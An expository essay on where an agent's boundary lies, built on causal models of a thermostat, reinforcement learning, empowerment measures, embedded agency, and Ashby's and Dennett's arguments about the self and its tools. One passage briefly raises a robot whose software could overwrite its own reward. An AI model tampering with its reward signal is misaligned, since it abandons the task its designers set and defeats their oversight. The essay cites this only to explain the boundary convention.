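# Agency as control over variables, and where the boundary of an agent lies

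## What it means to ask where an agent ends

An agent is something that acts in an environment. Examples in the textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* include a person, a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation. Agents receive information through sensors, such as eyes or a thermometer, and act through actuators, such as muscles or a motor. Theories of agents in biology, philosophy, economics and computer science usually start from a division between the agent and everything else.

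To ask where an agent ends is to ask which of a system's variables belong to the agent and which belong to its environment. A variable is a feature of the system that can take different values, such as a room's temperature or a switch's position. The division between the two groups is the agent's boundary, and it need not follow a skin or a casing. A thermostat's plastic cover encloses a sensor and a switch, but someone could reasonably count the heater across the room as part of the device, or count only the switch as the device.

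### Agency, control and the boundary

Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether a system is an agent, how much it can control, and which variables belong to it.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and cognitive science. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The boundary is an odd item on this list, because without one we can't tell which system the other conditions apply to. Abel and colleagues grant that it may look different in kind from the rest, but their argument does not depend on this.

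One can also recognise goal-directed behaviour first and look for the boundary afterwards. Flint (2020) defined an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. A thermostat, a heater and a room together seem to fit this definition, because the temperature recovers after someone opens a window for a minute. But *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the definition doesn't specify which part of such a system is the agent and which part is its environment.

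Control comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, observe that a thermostat can control only the heater's output, while most humans have a wide range of physical and verbal actions. They list an agent's influence and its separation from the environment (by a cell wall, a skin or encrypted email) as different dimensions of agency. In their main example, Mr Jones turns on a sprinkler to keep his grass green. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model whose only variables are the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. He has less control than before, but whether he has also lost a part of himself depends on whether the sprinkler was ever inside his boundary. The claim that agency is simply the set of variables an agent uses to control others would settle both matters with one list, even though an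 agent's control can change without its boundary changing.

### A thermostat as a causal model

Talk of control needs an exact account of what affects what, and a heated room is enough to introduce it. *DesCert* (2022), a study of how to design software for certification, describes the usual arrangement. A thermometer senses the temperature at one spot, a thermostat turns the heater on or off according to the reading, and an operator sets the target. Five variables cover one hour in such a room:

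- G, the target temperature
- T, the room's temperature at the start of the hour
- M, the thermometer's reading
- H, the heater, which is 1 when on and 0 when off
- T′, the room's temperature at the end of the hour

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The main chain here is T → M → H → T′, and two further arrows run from G to H and from T to T′. A structural causal model adds equations that state how each variable depends on its direct causes and on chance. Suppose that the room loses one degree an hour and that the heater, when on, adds three:

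- M = T + e₁
- H = 1 if M is below G, otherwise 0
- T′ = T − 1 + 3H + e₂

The terms e₁ and e₂ stand for random influences, such as an error in the thermometer or a draught. Suppose both are zero, the target is 20 degrees, and the room is at 18. The thermometer reads 18, the heater comes on, and an hour later the room is at 20.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. To work out the effects, one replaces the equation for that variable with the chosen value, leaves the other equations alone, and solves again (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). For example, do(H = 0) means setting the heater to off, as when someone unplugs it. The room then falls to 17 degrees, while the reading stays at 18, because effects travel only along the arrows. Under do(M = 25) the heater goes off and the room again falls to 17. *To do or not to do* (Fadiga,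 Houzé and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a resident moves a lamp close to the temperature sensor, the lamp's heat skews the reading, and the home turns unexpectedly cold. Setting T′ to 25, by contrast, changes nothing else in the model.

One variable influences another if intervening on the first changes the probabilities of the second. Control is influence that something adjusts to bring the controlled variable to some values rather than others. A heater jammed on influences the room's temperature as much as a working one does, but this influence isn't control because nothing adjusts it.

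Correlations are a poor guide to either relation. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a classroom exercise, describes a householder who measures the outdoor temperature X each morning and sets an amount of cooling C, which is negative for heating. The indoor temperature is Y = X − C, plus noise. To keep Y at a target y₀ on average, the householder sets C = X − y₀, with some noise from careless measurement. Substituting this into the equation for Y cancels X and leaves y₀ plus noise. Records from this house would show no correlation between outdoor and indoor temperature, even though outdoor temperature directly affects indoor temperature. If someone intervenes to hold C constant, the dependence reappears.

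An intervention in this sense is a suitably independent outside cause, with no essential connection to human action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. Lightning that cuts the heater's power counts as one. Explaining agents in terms of interventions therefore avoids the circularity that would arise if an intervention required an experimenter, who is already an agent.

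The choice of variables matters more. If we leave the reading, M, out of the graph, the room's temperature becomes a direct cause of the heater's state instead of acting only through M, even though nothing in the room has changed. A frame is the set of choices someone makes in describing a system, above all which variables to include and how finely to divide them.

One such choice is to give the start and the end of the hour separate nodes in the thermostat's graph. Without them the graph would contain a loop, because temperature affects the heater and the heater affects temperature. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) counts the thermostat among systems in which the loop is the mechanism itself, not an artefact of modelling. It also reviews attempts to treat loops directly, by solving for values that satisfy all the equations at once. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*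 (2021) instead gives the temperature a value at every moment. In its example the heater comes on below 19 degrees and goes off above 21, and an unheated room cools by 0.1 degrees per unit of time. If an intervention holds the heater off for 20 units, starting at 20 degrees, the room cools to 18, a full degree below the point at which the thermostat would have switched the heater on.

### Observation, action and reward

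Much of the technical work on agents uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. Sutton and Barto's widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the basic loop in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and a new observation. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. The function p(s′, r | s, a) fully describes the environment's behaviour by giving the probability of each next state s′ and reward r when the agent takes action a in state s.

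One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go back to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the robot. The thermostat's rule is also a policy. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) cites it as an example of the simplest kind, which uses only the current observation to choose an action and has no memory.

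The robot's policy fits in a table with two rows, but a policy that has to respond to camera images does not, so engineers compute it with a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the system acts and receives rewards, and a learning procedure adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. A thermostat could learn in a similar way if its rule used an adjustable number w in place of the target, it received a reward for every hour in which nobody in the room complained, and a program nudged w up or down accordingly. After training, engineers commonly freeze the parameters and run the finished policy.

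### Why the line is hard to draw

Sutton and Barto define the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. This definition works well once someone has decided what counts as the agent, but it gives little help with that decision. They write in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that, in practice, selecting a task's states, actions and rewards determines the boundary, so whoever sets up the task also sets the boundary. They illustrate the difficulty with an exercise about driving a car. The driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques of the tyres on the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Students must decide whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these levels or whether the choice is free.

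Causal models do not mark where an agent ends. The equations for the heated room, for example, treat the thermometer, the heater and the air alike. To represent a decision, researchers use a causal game, a similar model in which some variables are decisions, some are utilities (what the decision maker wants to be high) and the rest are matters of chance. The decision variables have no equations because the decision maker is free to choose a rule for them. Someone has to specify the decision variables beforehand, and Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often just assume which ones they are.

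*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how heavily theories of rational action rely on this assumption. It describes Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is in the same position. It considers all computable environments, gives more weight to those that short programs can produce, and selects the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because nothing that happens in the environment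 can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside the class that the first can consider, so guarantees proved for environments in that class no longer apply.

Emmy, Alexei's counterpart, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, and she has no well-defined input or output channels. She can also reason about herself and alter herself. Alexei can poke his universe and watch what happens, but Demski and Garrabrant write that "Emmy is the universe poking itself".

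This makes standard decision theory hard to apply, because it looks for the action a that maximises some function f(a) and so needs a function from actions to outcomes. The game gives Alexei such a function. Emmy does not have one, because her action is one more fact about the world. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take action A, then the probability of an outcome B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 and therefore undefined. An intervention avoids the division by zero, because do(A) sets the action regardless of what would have caused it. But using it requires having already picked out A as the variable that Emmy sets, which presupposes a boundary between her and the rest of the world. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, Emmy might think she controls both or only one, depending on where she draws that boundary.

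The environment can also change how an embedded agent works. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent sensitive to a state of the world if that state changes how the agent's sensors, policy or actuators work. Simulated agents have some of this sensitivity, because rewards alter their parameters during training. But the simulation typically can't change their basic set of actions, their senses or their learning algorithm. Living organisms have no such protected parts, and neither does a thermostat whose contacts rust in a damp room.

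In the experiments of *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), features of the environment served reinforcement-learning agents as a form of external memory, and the paper concludes that a memory process can cut across the conventional boundary. This is evidence that a function can extend across the boundary, which is compatible with leaving the boundary where it was. Modelling the agent as part of the environment from the start does not remove the need to locate the boundary either. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as one large computation that also simulates the agent, but it characterises the agent's capabilities by its input-output behaviour, so it still needs a way to tell which signals go in and which come out.

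### Four test cases

Several cases are hard for any proposal about where an agent ends. People can raise a hand at will but cannot stop their heart at will, even though they depend on the heart more. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature by a rule that somebody else wrote and that it cannot revise. A trained network acts through parameters that earlier training produced, and several machines can run copies of it at once. In an actor-critic learning system, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how good they are. The critic could count as half of the agent or as part of the actor's surroundings.

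## Whether agency is the set of variables an agent uses to control others

The claim that agency is the set of variables an agent uses to control other variables is ambiguous, because "agency" can mean the variables through which an agent acts, everything that does the controlling, or a relation between what controls and what it controls. These readings do not all face the same objections.

### Three versions of the claim

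According to the action version, agency is the set of action variables. The thermostat has only one, the heater's state H. A person's would include the positions of her limbs and the sounds she makes. The case for this version is that an agent can affect the world only through its actuator, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper on measuring control. If a fault freezes H, the thermostat loses control of the room, whatever happens inside it.

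The controller version includes every variable that does some of the controlling. For the thermostat, these are H, the reading M and perhaps the target G. If someone cuts the wire from the thermometer, the thermostat influences the room without controlling it, like a heater jammed on, so M must have been doing some of the controlling. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides a person's states similarly. Observable states belong to surfaces such as the eyes and skin. Autonomous states, which the agent has agency over, belong to the nervous system and muscles.

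The relation version defines agency as a relation between a controlling set, a controlled set and a target, rather than as a set. For example, the thermostat uses H to keep T′ near 20 degrees. The heater also affects the electricity bill, but nothing adjusts the heater to bring the bill to a particular value. A list of the heater's variables would be the same in both cases, so we have to name the controlled variable and the target to say what is under control.

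*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure a relation of this kind. The method starts with a candidate decision variable, a candidate target variable and a utility function that depends on the target. It then models how a system would behave if it achieved a given level of utility and was otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better this model predicts the system's actual behaviour than a uniformly random guess does, using the utility level that gives the best predictions.

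Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right with equal probability and moves one way or the other. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, one that goes to it 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that moves at random scores nothing. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.19 for the first two mice.)

### Measuring influence with a switch

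The mouse's score measures how well a goal explains its behaviour. To measure influence itself, Klyubin and colleagues borrowed a quantity from information theory, where a channel is anything that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, possibly with errors. They treat the agent's action A as the signal sent and a later state S′ as the signal received. The mutual information between the two is the average number of bits that the received signal contains about the sent one:

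I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)]

The sum runs over every pair of an action a and a later state s′. Its value depends partly on p(a), which is how often the agent performs each action. The channel's capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest value that any distribution of actions could produce. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to its own later sensor readings:

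Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A can also stand for a sequence of actions, in which case S′ is the state after the last action. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the same formula and adds a term that selects which components of S′ to count.

Mutual information is symmetric, so by itself it can't show whether a switch affects a lamp or the lamp affects the switch. Capacity is asymmetric because calculating it means choosing the actions freely, which makes each one an intervention. Capacity is above zero exactly when A influences S′.

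Take a switch with two positions and a lamp that it turns on or off. If someone chooses each position half the time, the lamp is on half the time, and an observer who sees neither has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. With a reliable switch, learning the position removes all of that uncertainty, so the capacity is 1 bit. Now suppose the switch does the opposite of what the person asks a quarter of the time. After learning the position, the observer still has this much uncertainty:

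−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits

A switch that works three times in four therefore has a capacity of about 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of the capacity of one that always works. A switch that works half the time has a capacity of zero.

These figures describe what someone could do with the switch. With a reliable switch, a person who chooses "on" nine evenings in ten generates 0.47 bits of mutual information, and a person who never touches it generates none, but the capacity is 1 bit in both cases. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the measure, stresses that the measure covers only potential information flow.

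Measuring the influence an agent actually exerts instead, by calculating the flow of information under its real policy, gives well-behaved controllers too low a score. A thermostat that always follows its rule scores zero, because its past readings determine its actions, so the actions carry no information that those readings did not already contain. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, find the same for a person who pursues a known goal without any randomness. They compare several measures of power and deny that any of them is the amount of control the person exerts.

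Capacity also doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A switch with its labels reversed has a capacity of 1 bit, the same as a correctly labelled one. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a robot decides whether a person can move towards any of four possible goals or can only flip seven toggles that don't affect whether she reaches one. Over three steps, the toggles give her 9 bits of capacity but no chance of reaching a goal, while being able to move gives her about 3.7 bits and lets her reach whichever goal she has. A robot that maximised her capacity would give her the toggles. This favours the relation version, because the two options differ in whether she can influence the variables her goals are about.

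### Why capacity does not locate the boundary

When a person turns on a lamp, a nerve signal moves her hand, her hand moves the switch, and the switch controls the lamp. If all four have two states and every link is reliable, the capacity from each of the first three to the lamp is 1 bit. The action version requires singling out one of those three as her action variable, but capacity doesn't distinguish between them.

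The problem gets worse when a link is unreliable. If the hand slips and does the opposite a quarter of the time, the capacity from the nerve to the lamp falls to 0.19 bits, while the capacity from the switch stays at 1 bit. In a simple chain like this one, capacity can only stay the same or rise as the starting point moves closer to the outcome. A rule that selects the variable with the highest capacity would therefore never favor the nerve over the switch, and it could equally well place the person's actions in the lamp's wiring.

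Klyubin and colleagues recognized that what an agent does depends on where one looks. You may assume that you control your hand, they write, while a neurosurgeon may notice that you can also make a particular neuron fire. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if we look only at the page, but different results if we include what the reader feels. They therefore define what an agent does solely in terms of what it perceives. This convention is workable, but it takes the agent's sensors and actuators as given, so the boundary has to come from another rule, such as Sutton and Barto's, under which anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it.

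### Influence without agency

Suppose a rock rolls into a pipe and blocks the water. Its position influences the flow, since the water runs again if someone pulls the rock out. The rock has two positions, in and out, so the capacity from its position to the flow is 1 bit, the same as for the switch. If influence were sufficient for agency, the rock would be an agent.

A defender of the claim can reply that the rock doesn't choose its position. The 1 bit describes what a plumber could do with the rock, but the rock itself has only one option, and a channel with only one possible input has zero capacity. I think this reply is correct, but it relies on already knowing whose options the two positions are.

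Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, propose a test that rules out the rock without mentioning choice. They define a system's plasticity as the extent to which its observations influence its actions, so a system that always gives the same output, like the stuck rock, has none. They conjecture that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. But a rock that shifts when the water pressure gets high and rolls back when it drops would seem to pass, because it and the water influence each other, although it is no more an agent than the stuck rock.

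The thermostat and the room raise a different problem, because each influences the other. Abel and colleagues show that their definitions of agent and environment are symmetric, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment. They also prove that an agent's plasticity always equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment always equals its environment's plasticity. This symmetry is appropriate for a poker game, where both players are agents and each is the other's environment. But it also means that the room passes the test for agency whenever the thermostat does.

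A target looks like the obvious way to break the tie. The thermostat keeps the temperature near 20 degrees, and it is tempting to say that the room doesn't keep the heater near anything. In the simple model of the heated room, though, it does. With a loss of one degree an hour, a gain of three from the heater and no random influences, the temperature cycles through 20, 19 and 21 degrees, and the heater runs one hour in three. Two changes show how symmetric the arrangement is:

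- If someone raises the target to 22, the temperature settles two degrees higher, but the heater still runs one hour in three.
- If someone opens a vent and doubles the heat loss, the temperature cycles between 18 and 20, close to where it was, but the heater runs two hours in three.

The thermostat holds the temperature roughly steady when the heat loss changes, and the room holds the heater's running time steady when the target changes. A real room loses heat faster when it is warmer, so its symmetry with the thermostat is only approximate. Still, one can describe the room as the controller and find a target for it. The difference is that somebody chose the thermostat's rule for its effect on the temperature, and would have chosen another if heaters cooled rooms, whereas the room's heat loss did not come about because of its effect on the heater. This dependence on consequences is adaptation,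 which MacDermott and colleagues consider the most important feature of goal-directed agents.

### Agency without influence

If the claim is right, an agent that loses all its influence also loses its agency. When Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he may keep turning the tap every dry morning. The action version leaves unclear whether he is still an agent, because he still sets his action variable but no longer controls anything with it. If the set can include only variables that do control others, his set is empty in the model with just the sprinkler and the grass.

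In every model of a completely paralysed person's surroundings, the set of variables she uses to control others is empty. She may still want a drink, notice that the glass is out of reach and decide to ask for it. Suppose a surgeon later restores the use of one hand and she picks up the glass. As it stands, the claim that agency is this set implies that her agency ended with the paralysis and began again with the operation. It does not explain why she uses the recovered hand to act on the wishes she had before.

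MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of the word "agent" cover a completely paralysed person, but they reserve it for goal-directed systems that act. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* builds this choice into its measure, which gives a score of zero to any system whose decisions cannot affect the utility, whatever its policy. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "agent" means. It is harder to dismiss the question of where the paralysed person ends, because she is still distinct from the bed and the ventilator, and an empty set of action variables cannot determine the boundary between them.

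### Circularity, policies and degrees

Saying that an agent "uses" variables seems to presuppose the agent. Da Costa and colleagues, for example, first separate the agent's states from the environment's, then pick out the autonomous states as those the agent has agency over. Assuming an agent is harmless in a paper about how agents behave, but a definition of agency can't do so.

One can remove the circularity from the definition by replacing "uses" with a description of control that mentions no agent. The thermostat's rule adjusts H in response to M, which brings T′ towards G, and this description refers only to variables and equations. The procedure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* takes the same approach, since one can nominate any variable in a causal model as a candidate decision and see how it scores. But removing the circularity does not guarantee that the controlling variables make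 up one agent, because somebody has to nominate the candidates and several overlapping sets may score well.

A more damaging objection is that a set of variables leaves out the agent's policy. *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) compares three artificial defenders in a simple game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step in the direction it points, and the defender blocks the attack by moving the same way. The first defender has fixed connections that always produce the right move. The second moves at random and succeeds half the time. The third also starts by moving at random, but each successful move makes it more likely to repeat that move when the same arrow appears.

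The hard-wired, random and learning defenders all have the same two inputs and the same two outputs, so the action version implies that they have the same agency. Räz accepts only the learner as a candidate for even rudimentary agency. The learner acquired its tendencies by interacting with the attacker, while designers fixed the hard-wired defender's behavior and chance determines the random one's. In another scenario, the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. A learner can recover, but a hard-wired defender would go from blocking every attack to blocking none.

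Someone who thinks a hard-wired controller can have a little agency will resist Räz's conclusion, but it is hard to deny that the three defenders differ in some way that matters. Adding the policy to the set as another variable, the natural repair, does not capture this difference, because all three defenders have a policy variable. They differ in its value, or in how it came to have that value, and the set includes neither. The relation version does better here because it gives different scores to a mouse that runs to the cheese and a mouse that wanders at random, even though they have the same variables.

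Finally, control comes in degrees, which a set of variables can't represent because each variable is either in the set or not. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a row of rooms numbered from 0 to n, each with a lever and a light. In room i, pulling the lever determines the light with probability i/n, and otherwise chance does. The variables are the same in every room, but the mouse's control over the light rises from none in room 0 to complete in room n. On their account, more control doesn't simply mean more agency, either. They prove an upper limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same stretch of time, so an agent can't maximize both.

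A defender could set a threshold or assign a number to each variable in the set. Any threshold above zero would be arbitrary, and a threshold of zero would include a switch that works 51% of the time, with a capacity of about 0.0003 bits. Assigning numbers to individual variables doesn't work for a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, where flipping either switch changes the lamp. If the upstairs switch is left alone, the downstairs switch has a capacity of 1 bit. If someone keeps flipping the upstairs switch at random, the downstairs switch has a capacity of zero. A person who operates both switches has 1 bit in total, not 2. The degree of control depends on the whole set of variables and the circumstances, so we can't calculate it by adding up scores for each variable.

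### Being an agent and having control

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) distinguishes agenthood from agency, which the claim treats as one. A package of variables has agenthood if it persists and has an interface through which it can act. Its agency is the difference its actions make to what happens outside it.

Tsiokos tests this distinction in a small simulated world. A system moves left or right around a ring, and noise can damage it. Its moves and repairs use up a budget. Tsiokos measures persistence by counting viable states, which are those from which some series of actions within the budget is certain to keep the system within safe limits. Tsiokos measures control as empowerment, calculated over pairs of actions that the budget covers.

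The standard version of this world has 64 viable states and a median empowerment of 1.66 bits. The order of moves matters because a move's effect depends partly on when it happens. When Tsiokos removes this dependence on timing, there are still 64 viable states, but median empowerment drops to 1.12 bits. In a separate test, greater skill, meaning fewer slips, raises it from 0.73 to 1.34 bits with the same available moves. Control can therefore change considerably while the system persists as before and has the same action variables. Without repair, no states are viable. Tsiokos reports zero empowerment in that case, but that value is set by convention when there are no viable states, so it isn't separate evidence that control is lost.

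Two null cases check for false signs of control. In the first, the world changes from step to step but only one action is available, and empowerment is zero over one, two and three steps. In the second, an outside schedule determines what happens next, and the system's actions have no effect. Empowerment is zero if the modeller correctly treats the schedule as part of the surroundings, but 1 bit if the modeller treats it as the system's action. Similarly, a person standing next to a lamp on a timer would be credited with controlling the lamp if we counted the timer as part of the person. Since empowerment depends on where the modeller has already drawn the boundary, a high value can't justify drawing it there.

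Tsiokos acknowledges that the paper assumes the interface rather than discovering it, and that it offers no theory of goals, since a system with high empowerment can still be aimless. The separation is also incomplete, because the working definition of an agent requires persistence and some empowerment, so the paralysed person would not qualify. The simulations support the weaker claim that control is not enough for agency without something lasting to exercise it.

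### What the claim needs

A definition that handles these cases has to mention more than variables. It could say that, in a given frame, a system has agency over certain variables to the extent that its policy adjusts its actions to what it observes and thereby brings those variables closer to a target than random actions would. This definition attributes agency to the mouse and the working sprinkler but not to the stuck rock, and it allows for degrees. To exclude the room, it must also require that the policy depend on the consequences of the actions, so that a different heater would have led to a different policy.

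Even as amended, the claim describes what a system does with its action variables but not which variables those are. The person who turns on the lamp brings it to the state she wants through a nerve, a hand and a switch, and the claim is equally true of all three. Saying that her actions begin at one of them requires a separate reason.

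## The limit of control, and whether organs and tools lie inside it

One reason to say that an action begins at a nerve rather than at a hand or a switch is that the person controls the nerve more completely. Sutton and Barto use a similar idea when they place anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside the agent. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes* they describe the boundary as the limit of the agent's absolute control, regardless of what the agent knows. Someone can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it, and the cube is outside her whether or not she understands it.

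### What absolute control leaves inside

An agent can change a variable arbitrarily if it can give the variable any of its possible values at will. Few variables meet this condition. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* separates an agent's commands from the actions that result. For example, a purchasing agent has full control over whether it issues a command to buy 12 rolls of paper at $2.10, but the purchase may fail because the store has run out or the price has changed.

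Muscles are like the purchase, because they can tire, cramp or meet a load they can't lift. Sutton and Barto therefore place a person's muscles and skeleton in the environment, along with a robot's motors and mechanical linkages. They also place sense organs there. A person can point her eyes where she likes, but she can't choose what she then sees. If she could, her sight would give her no information about the world.

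An animal or robot presumably computes its rewards inside its own body, but Sutton and Barto still place this computation outside the agent, because the reward defines the agent's task. If the can-collecting robot could set its reward to any number, it would have no need to look for cans. This reason differs from the one about muscles, which is that they sometimes fail. A robot's software might well be able to overwrite the number that records its reward. The robot has the task its designers intended only if its reward is beyond its control, and a badly built robot could violate that condition.

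The rule can also place similar machinery on different sides of the boundary. In one of the chapter's examples, a learning system runs a bioreactor, a large vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces useful chemicals. Its actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, which lower-level controllers try to reach by working the heaters and motors. The learning system can set a target of 40 degrees at will, even if the vat never gets that warm. In another example, a robot arm has to move objects quickly and smoothly, so the learning system chooses the voltage for each motor itself. A motor's electrical signal is therefore an action for the robot arm's learning system but part of the environment for the bioreactor's.

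*Understanding Intelligence*, a book on designing agents modelled on animals and humans, places the boundary much further out. Its "complete agents" include everything they require to behave in the real world, so their motors and sensors are part of the agent. Each boundary suits its purpose, since writing a learning algorithm requires knowing which signals the algorithm can set, whereas anyone building a robot to survive outdoors has to consider its legs as well.

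### Ashby's sculptor

The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby thought that this sort of freedom had almost no limit. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) he treats an organism and its environment as a single system, because each constantly affects the other. The two are plainly distinct anatomically, but Ashby argues that if we ask only how the system works, the dividing line becomes "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary".

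Ashby's first example is a mechanic with an artificial arm repairing an engine. We can count the arm as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. Likewise, a sculptor's chisel and the bones of his arm can each be counted as part of the mechanism that shapes the marble or as part of the material his nervous system has to control. A child learning to eat has to chew bread without biting his tongue, so both bread and tongue are environment for the cerebral cortex. Ashby even plans to treat one group of neurons in the cortex as the environment of another.

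He considers these divisions harmless because he always analyses the whole system and divides it only to make it easier to describe. When someone rides a bicycle, we can count the rider's lean from the vertical as one of his own variables or as one of his environment's, and we will make the same prediction about whether he will fall. Counting the heater as part of the thermostat instead of part of the room doesn't change the temperature either, but it does change how we describe a failure. If the heater burns out, we would say that the thermostat is broken if the heater is part of it, and otherwise that the thermostat is working in a difficult environment.

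Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the chisel and the sculptor's bones are both outside the agent, because the chisel can slip and the bones can break, so the sculptor has absolute control over neither. The rule therefore seems to remove Ashby's freedom to choose where to draw the boundary. But the same reasoning applies to everything further inside the sculptor.

### The shrinking argument

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

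1. A variable is inside an agent's boundary only if the agent has full control over it.
2. An agent lacks full control over a variable if something could stop the variable from taking the value the agent chose.
3. A cramp could stop a person's hand from moving as she chose, so her hand is outside.
4. An anaesthetic could block the nerve to the hand, so the nerve is outside.
5. A stroke could silence the part of the motor cortex that sends signals down the nerve, so the motor cortex is outside.
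6. Whatever drives the motor cortex could also fail, and so could whatever drives that.

If all this is right, no part of her body is inside her boundary. Either the boundary contains nothing, or she is a chooser who has no parts and whom nothing could interfere with.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett mocked this retreat in *Elbow Room* (1984): "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything." In a footnote to his later book *Freedom Evolves*, he calls this probably the most important sentence in *Elbow Room* and regrets having put it in parentheses. *FreedomEvolves*, a page of reading notes by ^z (2023), reproduces the footnote. Dennett meant the sentence ironically, and wanted readers to conclude that they could internalise a surprising amount by thinking of themselves as large. He also saw why the small self is tempting. A person raising her arm easily imagines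 that part of her brain gives an order, which the arm obeys, and that she fetches her reasons from a store elsewhere in the brain. Each time she treats a part of herself as something separate, less of her remains.

In *Freedom Evolves* Dennett uses the sentence against Robert Kane, a philosopher who wants some human decisions to be undetermined. *Who are you* (2003), a commentary on the book, explains that Kane's proposal depends on defining a container in which the indeterminism can act. Dennett takes this idea to its conclusion, where the container is a small pearl that grants free will, and replies that a person's identity includes her entire brain. The commentary then asks why the line should fall between brain and body, a fair question for anyone who stops the argument at premise 5.

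Neuroscience doesn't offer a natural stopping point either. Ismael's *On Being Someone* sets out the sceptical case that nothing in the head corresponds to a self that controls behaviour. A neuroscientist finds neurons sending signals to other neurons, but no single place where the signals come together and action begins.

Weakening premise 1 to require only a high degree of control may not save the rule. Control is never complete, as Babcock and McShea point out in *Agency as Internal Control*: a Porsche gives a driver more control than a minivan does, and a leg sometimes doesn't do what its owner wants. But suppose a woman with a tremor can move her hand as she intends four times in five, while her voice-operated lamp responds correctly to her commands 99 times in 100. Any threshold between these figures would count the lamp as part of her but not her hand.

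Perhaps directness matters more than reliability. To turn on the lamp she has to speak, whereas she can move her hand without first doing anything else. A nerve signal comes first, but she can send it only by trying to move her hand. This test keeps the hand inside the agent's boundary, but the boundary can still expand, because directness changes with practice. Someone new to a white cane attends to his grip and works out what the tip has touched, while an experienced user feels for the kerb. By this test the cane becomes part of him as he learns to use it.

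It is better to reject premise 1 altogether, because it treats the agent as separate from everything it controls and so makes each part of the body an instrument for something further back. A person's motor cortex is part of her because it does some of her controlling, and she need not also operate it. A stroke there damages her, rather than depriving her of a tool. Dennett makes a similar point about decisions in another passage that ^z copies out: "You are not out of the loop; you are the loop." He sees the work of deciding as spread over time and across the brain.

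The difficulty is that loops extend beyond the skin. As the sculptor works, a loop runs from his brain through his hand and chisel to the marble, then back through his eyes. All of it helps determine the next blow, but the marble is not part of the sculptor. Goldstone (2019), in *Building Inner Tools*, notes that some philosophers enlarge the person to include her tools, while arguments that people lack personal culpability in effect make the person smaller.

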